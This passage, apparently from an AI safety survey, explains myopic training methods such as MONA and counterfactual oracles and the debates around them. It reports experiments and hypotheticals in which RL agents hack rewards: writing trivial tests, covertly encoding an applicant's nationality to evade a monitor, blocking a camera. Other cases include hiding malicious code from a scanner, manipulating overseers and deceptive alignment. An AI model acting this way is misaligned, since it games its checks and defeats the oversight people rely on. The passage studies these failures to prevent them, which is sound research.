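None of these experiments shows that a student acquires its teacher's long-term goal as a goal. Even the results on simple preferences are ambiguous. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that in earlier preference studies, the teacher always liked the thing being tested. A student may name owls more often because it has come to like them, or just because the concept of an owl comes up more readily. Using a teacher that hates owls could help separate these explanations.

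A student can also acquire a less specific trait than its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher whose favorite color was emerald sometimes increased its student's preference for green more than for emerald.

Dubiński and colleagues wanted to know whether distillation can spread scheming, or secret loyalty to a person or government. They studied skills, triggers and chess hacking as stand-ins because the more serious traits are hard to produce and measure reliably. Their chess student might have learned to pursue winning at any cost, or only to edit game files. Its behavior on the original task fits both possibilities, so researchers would have to change the task to distinguish them, for instance by protecting the files and checking whether the student looks for another way to win.

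A test for long-term goals would also need a teacher known to have such a goal. The teachers in these experiments got their traits from prompts, steering vectors or fine-tuning on examples, and nobody established that any teacher was pursuing an outcome beyond its immediate task.

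## Approval from a far-sighted overseer

An overseer can train a student by rating its actions on how useful they are likely to be, rather than by giving it actions to copy. The student learns to choose the actions that get the highest rating. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which learn from an overseer's approval instead of from the outcomes of their actions. Farquhar and colleagues describe his aim as similar to that of their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). They give the idea a formal objective and test it. In an interview with Filan, co-author David Lindner said that Christiano's post already had many of the relevant ideas, and that the team had asked how to implement them in a language-model agent.

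MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognize the bad behavior. Developers usually fix reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which fails if they never notice. Adding a monitor to the reward can make the problem worse. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending malicious code, and a scanner that checks outgoing code. If RL penalizes the agent whenever the scanner catches it, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An overseer who rates steps by whether they seem useful has no reason to prefer compressed code, even if they never thought of hidden malicious code.

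### MONA's objective

Ordinary RL looks for the action with the highest total of immediate and later rewards:

$$\arg\max_a\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\Big)$$

MONA replaces the sum over later steps with a rating of the current one:

$$\arg\max_a\big(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and the approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the spend-or-save game, the score of 1 for spending is all immediate reward, and the 2.7 for saving is all approval.

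Many developers already reward individual steps, a practice called process supervision. Lindner pointed out that they usually still optimize the sum of those rewards, so an early step can get credit for making a later one easier. MONA prevents this by training each step only on its own reward.

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about **control incentives**. An agent has a control incentive on a state or reward if controlling it would let the agent do better. When a MONA agent takes an action, it has a control incentive on the state that action directly affects, on the immediate reward and on the approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary RL agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from the current step to the end of the episode.

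The proof uses a diagram whose arrows represent causal effects. A control incentive on a quantity exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts toward the action's score. In both ordinary RL and MONA, an action can affect the next state, the state after that and a reward ten steps later, but only ordinary RL counts that distant reward toward the action's score.

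The theorem covers only incentives, but a learner can also do harm without an incentive. A step that earns high approval for good reasons might happen to set up a hack that the learner could complete in one more step. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, but they could not prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of hacks. They also note that a model may pursue a long-term hack because of a "character" it acquired elsewhere in training.

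### Misleading the overseer within one step

The theorem does not remove the learner's incentive to influence the approval itself. Suppose the learner in the spend-or-save game can attach a note to its action, and a misleading note raises the overseer's rating from 2.7 to 5. A MONA learner that tries the note will learn to write it, because training to maximize approval favors actions that look better than they are. A clone of an honest expert will not, because the expert would never write the note and any departure from what the expert did increases the clone's loss.

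Sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, is a hack of this kind, and MONA does nothing to stop it. Letting the learner explain its action before the overseer rates it makes such hacks more likely, although the explanation may also help the overseer understand a good plan. Farquhar and colleagues argue that overseers can more easily detect a hack that fits into one step, since the learner has fewer ways to mislead them and less chance to reach situations they don't understand. They advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and combining MONA with other methods of improving the ratings.

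### Writing tests and making loan decisions

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards at each step. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and had two steps per episode.

In the first experiment, the model received a short programming problem in plain English. It wrote ten test cases, and a fixed copy of the model rated them for validity and correctness. It then wrote a program and received a reward based on the fraction of its own tests that the program passed. The developers gave the test-writing reward a tenth of the weight of the programming reward. They trained on 649 problems and held back 500 for evaluation.

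The rater had no instructions to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. Lindner gave the example of a model that has to count something in a list. It can write tests that use only an empty list, where the correct answer is zero, and then submit a program that always returns zero.

Suppose, for example, that thorough tests get a rating of 0.95 and the model's program passes 70% of them, while trivial tests get 0.85 and the program passes them all. Ordinary RL adds a tenth of the rating to the pass rate, so it favors the trivial tests (0.085 + 1 = 1.085) over the thorough ones (0.095 + 0.70 = 0.795). At the test-writing step, MONA compares only the scaled ratings, 0.095 and 0.085, so it favors the thorough tests.

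Over ten runs of each method, ordinary RL achieved higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests, where MONA's did better. Both models tried the trick during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced it.

Filan asked why a model trained with MONA would avoid trivial tests, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner replied that the rater probably favored thorough tests slightly, despite its instructions. He considered this realistic, because a human would also find ten nearly identical tests a bit odd. The team did not run a version that rewarded only correctness. If the rater had been indifferent, MONA would have neither reinforced nor discouraged trivial tests, and the result would have depended on what the model already tended to write.

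A one-step hack was still possible because the program could list the expected answer to each test. Models sometimes did this, and did so more often under ordinary RL. The developers discouraged it with a penalty of 0.002 per character, so ten special cases of 40 characters each would add 0.8 to the penalty.

In the second environment, the model summarized a synthetic loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any reference to it. The model then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only its own summary. The designers built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched nationality but matched whether income exceeded expenses only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one −1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

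MONA reached roughly that level, while ordinary RL exceeded it. The ordinary agent conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries without naming it, so the monitor almost never penalized the agent. To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application and kept the rewarded decision the same. The ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.

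The monitor itself contributed little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still passed nationality on without mentioning it. The loan results are therefore evidence mainly about the short optimization horizon and only slightly about the value of far-sighted approval.

Filan also wondered why the MONA agent did not exploit accidental traces of nationality in its summaries, since MONA rewards the second step for reading such traces, though not the first step for leaving them. Lindner suspected that the RL training was too weak to find them, and said that stronger optimization might. He thought accidental traces were more likely in this task, where the agent needs to convey only one bit, than in tasks that require more information.

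### Camera Dropbox and noisy foresight

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. But it can push a box in front of the camera and then deliver two. For example, delivering one box in 8 steps would give a return of 0.92, while blocking the camera and delivering two in a total of 20 steps would give 1.80.

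In this experiment, the researchers varied the optimization horizon, which is the number of steps whose rewards are counted when evaluating an action. They computed the approval from a policy that delivers exactly one box. A learner with a one-step horizon delivered one box, while learners with long horizons blocked the camera.

To imitate an overseer with poor foresight, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, which made the one-step learner complete the task less reliably. A somewhat longer horizon helped by letting the learner rely more on the actual reward. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon length gave strong performance without hacking. With no approval, the learner needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than a learner with very noisy approval, apparently because some of the random ratings rewarded steps toward the camera.

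The horizon at which hacking began also depended on how complicated the hack was. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons remained safe. A designer who does not know what hacks exist cannot calculate the longest safe horizon and has to guess cautiously.

Another test used PPO, a common RL algorithm for neural networks. Ordinary PPO learned to block the camera in two of three runs. The researchers then used MONA to train a policy that always blocked the camera, and the policy learned to deliver one box in about as many training steps as MONA needed from scratch. MONA therefore removed the trick from a policy that already used it, in addition to keeping the learner from discovering it.

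In all these grid experiments, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. The experiments show what happens if an overseer has good foresight, but not how to find such an overseer.

### When the overseer looks at the outcome

An overseer might try to improve their ratings by checking what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval, instead of asking a language model to rate the summary.

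Multi-step reward hacking returned. The summarizer quickly learned to write summaries that made the frozen model's decision depend on the applicant's nationality. This happened even though training still optimized one step at a time, with a discount factor of zero. The learner could not coordinate with its future self, because the frozen model never changed, but it could still learn which summaries led that model to the rewarded decision. In the diagram behind the theorem, this kind of approval adds an arrow from a later outcome to the current rating, which creates a path from the action through the outcome to a reward that training optimizes.

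The result raised a doubt about the original experiment, since a hack that works on a frozen model might not need the two steps to coordinate. Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary RL did first learn a hack that needed no coordination, but later in training it learned a better one that required both steps to work together.

There are many options between a pure prediction and a full observation. Farquhar and colleagues rank six, from the safest to the least safe:

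| How the overseer produces the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predict how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Rejects plans that they could not carry out |
| Predict how useful the action will be if the learner continues | Rejects good plans that they do not understand |
| Ask a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
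| Finish the task themselves and score the result | The learner can nudge them into completing a hack |
| Let an AI finish the task in a simulator and score the result | The learner can find any hack that works in the simulator |
| Run the whole task for real and repeat RL's calculations | The method is the same as ordinary RL |

They expect that predicting the action's usefulness will often be the right choice, and they used ratings of this type in their main experiments. Apart from the frozen-model experiment, they support the ranking only with argument.

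An overseer who relies on prediction alone can also let a hack through. Filan described an overseer who foresees that a plan will get a high reward but not how. For example, an AI might propose to set up a company or a computer program that will pursue a stated goal. The overseer may correctly expect it to reach the goal but be unable to work out that it will do so by cheating. An overseer who does not foresee the reward has no reason to approve the plan, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it. Lindner agreed that Filan's case would let the outcome influence the approval, and said that the team had no general solution. He thought such cases were less likely than the two safe ones.

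### A test with a learned overseer

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval with ratings from trained classifiers. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behavior, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two.

| | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
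|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The numbers for ordinary RL and perfect approval come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the published contrast without any new training runs. The learned-approval result is new, and Heath presents it as a pilot. Its training run lasted 1,536 steps, enough for about 31 episodes of the maximum length, while the original runs lasted around a million steps. Agents in the other pilot runs, which lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, also mostly failed to finish the task.

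An agent that has barely learned to push one box is unlikely to have learned to block a camera and push two, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the learned overseer is safe. The low success rate is equally weak evidence that the overseer is unhelpful. Heath attributes the results to undertraining. The classifiers also learned from examples labeled as hacks, and an overseer who cannot recognize hacking would not have such labels.

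### Rating actions without predicting outcomes

In 2020, Ngo and Shah disagreed about whether a human can rate actions well enough to train a capable agent, and whether the ratings would be any safer than rewards for outcomes. The design of MONA, a 2025 method with Shah as senior author, depends on the answers.

Ngo thought the overseer would need to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more. The programmers of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, only had to reward it for winning. He estimated that the program would have arrived years or decades later if they had needed to explain the advantage of each move before training it.

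He also gave the example of an agent sending an email that the overseer can't judge as good or bad. In ordinary RL, the overseer can give the email a reward of 0, wait for the reply and reward that, and the algorithm passes the credit back to the email. An overseer who has to rate the email right away can't use the reply. Observing later events can even help catch manipulation. If an agent drops its plan as soon as the overseer pays closer attention, the original plan was probably suspicious, and a later penalty could discourage it.

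Shah accepted that this was a handicap whenever humans can specify the reward correctly. But he pointed out that nobody can wait 100 years to see how an action turns out, so someone has to predict its long-term effects, and he did not trust the agent to predict them. He also expected mistakes in approval to do less damage than mistakes in a reward.

Ngo and Shah eventually narrowed their dispute to whether humans can rate an action without estimating its consequences. Ngo thought that for novel strategies they could not. An overseer would imagine the outcome and judge how good it was, which amounts to computing a reward in their head, so they might as well look at the real outcome. Shah replied that people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. Most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and he doubted that they first predict the results. He also mentioned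 an AI that was supposed to race a boat but went around in circles to collect points. A human rating its actions would not have approved of the circling.

Shah also expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent. In some proposals, humans judge each action with help from AI systems. This is slow, but the resulting ratings can train a faster agent. The agent could then surpass unaided humans without surpassing its overseer. Ngo had also considered this case and said he would need to think more about how such assistance would work.

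MONA's experiments bear on only part of this dispute. A language model rated test cases well enough to improve the final programs without seeing those programs. But writing tests for short programming problems is a familiar task with known good practices, the kind of task for which Shah's account is most plausible. Ngo was concerned with agents that find new strategies.

### Manipulation through an imagined future

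Ngo also argued that a prediction can be manipulated in much the same way as an observation. In his example, an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the complete novel contains pro-AI propaganda. To rate the opening paragraph, the overseer predicts how the novel will continue. They imagine the propaganda in detail, come to like it, and give the opening a higher rating.

The overseer's predictions might be too vague for this to work. Ngo answered that an overseer with vague predictions could not train an agent to do detailed work either. To approve of making a particular bolt, for instance, the overseer has to know that a rocket will need it months later. Hubinger objected that the argument doesn't apply to a model that learns to match the overseer's outputs, because the overseer never rates what that model produces. Ngo accepted this, but did not expect such imitation to be competitive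 with other methods.

When Filan raised the novel example, Lindner agreed that the propaganda-writing policy could be optimal under MONA. But he doubted that training would find it, because the story starts with an AI that already plans to manipulate its overseer, while training changes a model in small steps that each need approval.

Filan then offered a version without a scheming AI. A chemistry system happens to make a slightly intoxicating substance. The overseer imagines trying it, feeling good and approving, and so approves now. Each slightly stronger version gets a slightly higher rating. Lindner did not object to the logic, and said the question was how often the action that earns approval now would also set up a later hack.

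### Waiting for the full trajectory

Waiting to rate actions can let the overseer recover much of what it loses by rating them early. Shah suggested letting the agent finish an episode and then rating each action separately. Most deep RL algorithms already wait for a complete trajectory before they use any rewards, so this would require no major change. Ngo called this **semi-myopia**, because the training algorithm still optimizes one step at a time while the ratings use actual consequences.

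Ngo thought semi-myopia gave up most of the protection against manipulation. If an agent's first ten actions gradually mislead the overseer into thinking the result is excellent, an overseer who reviews the complete episode will rate all ten highly, and training will reinforce them, just as ordinary RL would after one large reward at the end. Shah agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation over a given number of steps should not wait that long before rating. Ngo in turn granted that semi-myopia makes it easier to train a capable agent, though it leaves the overseer more open to manipulation.

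The frozen-model experiment supports Ngo's warning. Approval in that experiment was based on an outcome that another model produced, and hacking still returned. Under semi-myopia, the learner's own later actions would produce the outcome. Those actions can adapt to the earlier ones, so the opportunity for hacking should be at least as large.

### What MONA costs, and how it compares with imitation

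Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will, almost by definition, achieve less measured reward than ordinary RL. This lower reward matters when the measured reward is accurate. Top players first took AlphaGo's Move 37, in its second game against Lee Sedol, for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because its value surprised the people who would have rated it.

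Filan thought this example was too pessimistic. Lee Sedol studied the move carefully, and commentators found it unusual but not foolish. Some of the openings that Go programs introduced might be a better example, because they look bad until a player follows them for about ten moves. Lindner suggested that a team of experts who debated a move at length might rate it correctly even if a single expert would not. He also said he can recognize good research proposals that he would never have thought of, which makes him optimistic that approval can train agents to surpass their overseers.

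Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in an ideal case, MONA does at least as well as imitation. Suppose the approval equals the return an expert would go on to earn after the action. MONA then picks the action with the highest value under the expert's policy, which is one step of policy iteration. Its expected return is therefore at least as high as the expert's from every state, while a perfect imitator only matches the expert. If the approval uses the values of an optimal policy, MONA's policy is also optimal.

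One step of improvement may still leave a learner far from the best policy. In the version of the spend-or-save game where the player can drop the 3, saving is worth 0.6 to an expert who collects 20% of the time. If that expert chooses to spend in half of the games and save in the rest, they average 0.8, and so does a perfect imitator. A MONA learner compares 1 for spending with 0.6 for saving, so it spends and earns 1. An ordinary RL learner would learn to save and always collect, earning 3. The MONA learner would also collect if it reached the second state, but it doesn't save because the approval for saving is based on how the expert would play from there.

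The guarantee concerns the measured reward and requires an overseer who knows the expert's values exactly. Human ratings will contain errors, so a learner that maximizes those ratings will favor actions that people rated too high.

Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems and would improve monitoring first. They suggest it for special cases where developers cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and do not trust a monitor to catch them all. A designer can also choose an intermediate horizon by counting rewards for a few steps and using approval for everything later. Lindner's rule of thumb was to use the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not reverse.

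It is unknown how much capability this would sacrifice in practice. Filan proposed training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgment of positions, to measure how far the program could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and also wanted tests on agents that people would actually build. His team had begun with more complex coding and multi-agent tasks, but the language models of the time did not explore them well enough for RL to work.

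## What the one-step loss still guarantees

People who propose short-sighted training as a safeguard hope that it will provide at least one of four guarantees:

- In training, the learner gains nothing by influencing later events.
- The learner acquires no strategy that the target process would not produce or endorse.
- Small errors in the targets cause only small harm.
- The trained model is itself short-sighted.

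Each can hold under the right conditions, but none follows from the form of the loss alone.

### Gaining from later events

Suppose many investors trust a program that predicts a company's share price at the end of each day, and training penalizes the squared difference between the prediction and the actual price. When the program predicts 100, the price usually ends up about 10 away, so the loss is about 100. When it predicts 0, everyone sells, the price falls to 0, and the loss is 0. Although the loss covers only a single prediction, it is lower for a program that ruins the company.

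Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains how to remove the advantage of such self-fulfilling predictions. An **oracle** is an AI system that only answers questions. A **counterfactual oracle** learns only from episodes in which nobody acts on its answer. In machine learning terms, this requires four things:

1. The oracle trains by supervised learning, with a simple measure of the distance between its answer and the label.
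2. The answer has no influence on the label. It stays in a protected system until a program computes the loss, although people may look at the question.
3. The oracle never stops learning, so it can adjust when the questions change.
4. A random draw, made after the oracle has answered, decides whether an episode is used for training.

Suppose the share-price program's prediction is kept sealed on one day in ten, and the program is trained only on those days. The price on sealed days stays near 100 whatever the program predicts, so a prediction of 0 has a loss of about 10,000. Investors read the prediction on the other days. The program cannot tell the two kinds of day apart, so its best policy is always to predict the price that would occur if nobody read the prediction. That prediction may be wrong on the days when investors do read it.

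Recordings of an expert who acted before the learner existed automatically meet the independence condition, as do labels from a finished chess engine. MONA's theorem gives similar protection for ratings that don't depend on results. That protection failed when the overseer used a frozen model's decisions as the rating.

Outcome-dependent targets violate the condition by design, because they give early steps credit for whatever followed, including successful cheating.

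Looped targets, such as those in Expert Iteration, are less straightforward because the network's current outputs affect the labels that the next search will produce. An ordinary gradient step on the current labels doesn't reward the network for this influence, but other ways of selecting models can.

A commenter on Dai's post described a learning rule that checks only the current episode. The rule replaces the model's weights with random ones if the model fails and leaves them unchanged if it succeeds. To survive for long under this rule, a model must succeed in many episodes in a row, so the rule favors models that use one episode to prepare for the next. Christiano replied that the rule optimizes total performance and ignores the boundaries between episodes. He said most commonly used algorithms converge, at least roughly, to optimizing each episode separately. He suggested checking a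 particular algorithm by asking whether it would be more likely to produce a policy that leads to high rewards in later episodes.

Hubinger pointed out that population-based training, which trains many models and copies the most successful ones, can explicitly reward performance across episodes. A developer could therefore train several models with a one-step loss and still select for long-horizon performance by keeping the one that does best over several months.

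Oracles can also interfere with one another. Suppose two banks each run a share-price oracle, seal its predictions on a random tenth of days, and train it on those days. If the banks draw the days independently, the second bank's prediction is public on 90% of the days when the first bank's oracle is training. Another commenter warned that oracles could learn from each other's influence in this way and eventually make manipulative predictions. The banks could prevent this by sharing one random draw.

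Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection, that the oracle might tamper with the physical system that computes the loss. Christiano answered that gradient descent would not optimize for tampering, and that the problem was which goal the model learns. A model that tries to make its answer match the label behaves the same way in training as one that tries to make the grader report a low loss, as long as neither tampers.

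Dai added that even the first model might change the label to match its answer. He concluded that designers would want a model that minimizes the loss while ignoring any influence it has on the label, and called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent". He had written that a secure, automatic grader makes reward hacking impossible, but later said he had changed his mind.

### Strategies the target process would not use

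The Hellinger bound on near-perfect imitation supports the second guarantee, but it covers only fixed targets and familiar conditions.

With looped targets, as in Expert Iteration, a student can acquire strategies its first teacher lacked, even if it imitates perfectly in every round. Changing how a model picks its outputs can have a similar effect, as it did for the chess models that played at a low temperature.

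When the training target is an overseer's approval, it matters whether an overseer who endorses every step would also endorse the whole plan. Turner argued in the 2020 exchange that dangerous plans are harder to learn from approval than from a reward. If he rated each action by whether it would lead to a fun adventure, many partly independent judgments would have to agree before the ratings favored seizing power. Ngo replied that the judgments are not independent, because the overseer rates every action by the same predicted outcome. If gaining power helps reach that outcome, the overseer may approve each step toward gaining power. Turner answered that a learner can manipulate an overseer without seeking power, so Ngo still had to explain why power-seeking in particular would get the highest ratings.

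The guarantee is weakest in states the loss never covered. Dai's list of problems that counterfactual oracles leave unsolved includes a version of Krueger's worry that inexact copies of people could have different goals from the originals. For example, an imitator might see someone buy paperclips, infer that people want as many paperclips as possible, and act on that inference in a situation that nobody had demonstrated.

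Training data can also affect behavior on subjects it doesn't mention. For example, student models trained on number sequences acquired their teacher models' preferences. An overseer could have approved every sequence without approving the preferences the students acquired.

Random selection of training episodes helps with new states. If any case might become a training case and the learner can't predict which, training cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a model that does well on them must also do well on average across all cases. But this gives little assurance against rare disasters. Suppose designers label a random 1% of cases. A model that misbehaves in 500 cases has less than a 1% chance of having none of them labeled, while a model that misbehaves once has a 99% chance. If that one action does irreversible harm, learning from it afterwards doesn't help. Dai also cautions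 that an oracle could perform very badly, and perhaps harmfully, while adjusting to new kinds of questions.

Someone else can also take control of the process that produces the target. An oracle trained to predict its label has to predict whatever the people or machines controlling the label will enter. Dai warns that if the oracle predicts a hostile government or AI system will take control, it might give answers that help the new controller at the current user's expense. The oracle would still be matching its target, but the target would no longer be what the designer intended.

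### Small errors in rewards and ratings

Shah's main argument for myopic training was that small errors in a reward can make catastrophic behavior optimal, while small errors in approval probably won't. Most simple rewards favor gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Training on approval favors these actions only if the overseer approves of them. He made this claim only about what training rewards, not about the goals a model might learn.

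In a boat race, a mistake in the reward can have a different effect from the same mistake in an overseer's ratings. Suppose finishing the race is worth 100 points, but a scoring mistake gives 1 point for hitting a buoy that the boat can circle every five steps. Over 1,000 steps, circling earns 200 points, so an RL learner never finishes. Suppose instead that an overseer rates steering toward the finish at 10 and circling at 0, and the same mistake raises the rating for circling to 1. The learner still steers toward the finish. The mistake can add up over many steps in the reward, but it affects a choice based on ratings only if the two ratings are within 1 point of each other.

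However, this advantage disappears if the overseer calculates the rating by adding up the points the boat will collect, because circling would then get a rating of 200. Ngo made this objection using the example of an agent that collects berries. If the overseer approves of whatever leads to more berries, the agent learns to gather power and resources just as it would with a berry reward. Shah replied that the overseer would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world. Ngo thought that an equally attentive overseer who gave rewards could penalize this too, and Shah answered that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

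Errors of the same size in ratings and in rewards give the same worst-case loss. If every rating is within ε of the optimal action value, picking the highest-rated action can lose up to 2ε of value at each step, or 2εT over T steps. If the rewards are instead wrong by up to ε per step, the worst-case loss over T steps is also 2εT. Shah's claim therefore requires the overseer's errors to be both small and of a kind that does not favor dangerous plans. Ngo made the related argument that the number of affected states is a poor measure of an error, because one small flaw in how the overseer forms ratings can affect many states.

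Demski thought a useful definition of myopic training should support Shah's claim, and that this depends on how errors enter. A berry collector trained on immediate approval gains nothing by building equipment to fool its judge, because the judge disapproves when it starts building. An RL agent that seeks approval over many steps might build the equipment anyway, expecting it to bring more approval later. An agent that learns to imitate this RL agent one step at a time would then build the equipment too, even though its own loss covers only one step.

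His other example was HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), a tree of copies of a person in which each copy can split a hard question into smaller ones and pass them down. If a loss adds independent noise to HCH's finished answers, each error affects only one answer, but errors that enter inside the tree can spread upward.

Suppose each person consults three copies of themselves, down to four levels below the top, for a total of 121 people. If each person independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, the final answer is right about 30% of the time. If nobody in the tree made mistakes and only the finished answer had a 1% chance of error, it would be right 99% of the time.

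Asking several copies the same question can correct independent errors. If three copies are each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. A majority vote doesn't help if all the copies share a false belief about what people value. Demski worried about this kind of error, where one wrong conclusion affects many later ones. Shared mistakes also did more damage than scattered ones when a small transformer learned multiplication from a flawed grader.

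### Whether the model is short-sighted

Shah, Ngo and Demski doubted that myopic training would produce myopic cognition, and Shah thought it especially unlikely for generally intelligent systems. Ngo expected that ordinary RL could produce myopic cognition just as well as myopic training could, however it was best defined. Hubinger also thought it plausible that non-myopic training could produce a myopic model.

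Hubinger cared more about the model's thinking than about the training method, because he saw myopic cognition as a solution to **deceptive alignment**. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. It gives something up now for a later benefit, so a model that never makes such trades should have no reason to deceive.

A model that cares only about its current episode can still behave as if it made such trades. For example, the button from the first section gives +1 now and −10 in the next episode. The model might assume that the model in the previous episode reasons exactly as it does. If both press, the current model gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if both refrain, it gets 0. Refraining therefore looks better, even though the model can't change the previous episode. Philosophers call this cooperation without causal contact **acausal trade**.

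Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. If pressing loses 10 points in every episode after the thousandth, a model that assigns more than a 10% probability to being in one of those later episodes will not press.

*Non-myopia stories* argues that myopic training selects against acausal trades because they lower the immediate reward. The two exceptions it gives are when the model has left training and no longer gets corrected, and when a trade raises the reward during training, for example by making the model deceptively aligned.

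### Two kinds of amplification

HCH is a difficult case for the fourth guarantee because a model could learn to imitate it one answer at a time while HCH plans decades ahead. Because HCH would be far too slow and expensive to run directly, AI safety researchers have proposed approximating it in rounds.

In **imitative amplification**, a person answers each question with help from copies of the current model. A new model then trains to reproduce the person's answers, and the process repeats with copies of the new model. If every round worked perfectly, the model would approach HCH. In **approval-based amplification**, the person uses the same kind of help to rate the model's answers, and the model trains to get high ratings.

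Hubinger exempted imitation from Ngo's argument about manipulation because of this difference. Shah asked how imitating HCH differed from relying on an overseer who predicts long-term effects, since HCH presumably chooses its answers for their long-term effects. Hubinger replied that HCH might consider how well its own actions would work, but never evaluates the model's actions.

The approval-based version loses this protection. It also violates the counterfactual-oracle condition, because the overseer reads the output before producing the target. Hubinger added that it does not necessarily lead to HCH.

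Ngo suggested letting HCH correct its earlier evaluations after seeing what happened. For example, it could judge a speech after the audience had reacted, or a business idea after someone had tried it. This would make the evaluations more accurate, but Hubinger pointed out that it turns imitative amplification into approval-based amplification.

Even imitative amplification has looped targets. The label for a question does not depend on the model's current answer to it, but it does depend on how earlier copies of the model answered its subquestions. A model that gave very simple answers now might therefore get easier targets in the next round. A gradient step on the current question does not reward this, but that protects against it only if nothing else selects models for their performance across rounds.

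### Ignoring one's influence on others

In a later discussion, Hubinger claimed that a model whose only goal is to imitate something that never deceives will not deceive, as long as its way of making decisions rules out acausal trade. He agreed that a useful imitator must fully understand long-term planning. By "myopic" he meant only that the model would have no reason to deceive anyone.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a decision theory that could meet this description, called "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT). An LCDT agent judges acts by their effects, as in ordinary causal decision theory, but assumes that its act cannot influence any other agent's decisions or its own later ones. In a causal diagram, it cuts the last arrow on every path from its decision to another decision, then predicts that other decision as it would before knowing its own choice.

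In one of the post's test problems, an agent tries to match a human's choice over a series of rounds. Suppose the first nine rounds are worth 1 point each and the last is worth 100. If the agent fails the first nine, the human will copy it in the last round, which guarantees 100 points. Otherwise the human chooses at random, so an agent that matches the first nine earns 9 + 50 = 59 points on average. A causal decision theorist therefore fails the first nine on purpose. An LCDT agent does not count its effect on the human's last choice, so it takes the points available in each round.

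Another test models deceptive alignment. The agent cannot tell whether it is in training, where defecting earns 1 and ends the game, or in deployment, where defecting earns 4. If one training step is followed by one deployment step, an agent that always defects earns 1, while one that defects with probability 5/8 earns about 1.56 on average. A planner therefore has a reason to behave well some of the time so that it can defect later. An LCDT agent assumes that its choice cannot affect the overseer, so it is indifferent between defecting and behaving well in training. It prefers to defect in deployment, and because it can't tell the two apart, it always defects. According to the post, this is the desired result because designers would catch the problem in training.

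LCDT also removes a reason to tamper with the target. If an agent that uses causal decision theory could alter its internal model of HCH, it might make HCH give the same answer to every question, which would be easy to imitate. An LCDT agent sees no benefit in this, because it assumes its decisions can't influence other agents, and HCH consists of other agents.

This restriction is severe, because an LCDT agent cannot even ask someone to open a door. If a person rates its answers, the agent is indifferent between them, since it assumes that its choice won't affect the rating. The post therefore recommends LCDT mainly for simulating HCH or similar systems.

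The protection also depends on how the agent represents the world. If it models a person as a collection of small mechanical parts and labels none of them as an agent, LCDT makes no cuts and allows deception. LCDT also allows long plans that work through machines, such as building an automated factory, if there is no agent on the path from the decision to the result. An agent that expects to go on deciding as it does now can take the first step of a plan and count on its later self to continue, but one that expects to do nothing afterwards has no reason to start. LCDT covers only how the agent makes decisions, so the parts that learn about the world might still plan.

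### Whether useful objectives bring planning back

Hubinger's critics doubted that a model could be both short-sighted and useful. One of them, drawing on an understanding of Eliezer Yudkowsky's views, argued that an accurate imitator will deceive in any situation where its target would. The critic added that an imitator too inaccurate to copy the deception will probably also lose the planning that made the target useful, because deception is one of the strategies that good planning discovers. Separating the wanted strategies from the unwanted ones would then require a filter about as complicated as human values.

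Hubinger accepted that imitating a deceptive target leads to deception, and answered that designers should choose a target that would not deceive. Safety then depends on finding a target that is both honest and capable. He thought HCH was probably safe but not capable enough. One of his stronger alternatives was to have the model output the hypothesis that scores highest when the prior plausibility HCH assigns it is multiplied by how well it fits the data. The critic thought this only moved the dangerous planning elsewhere.

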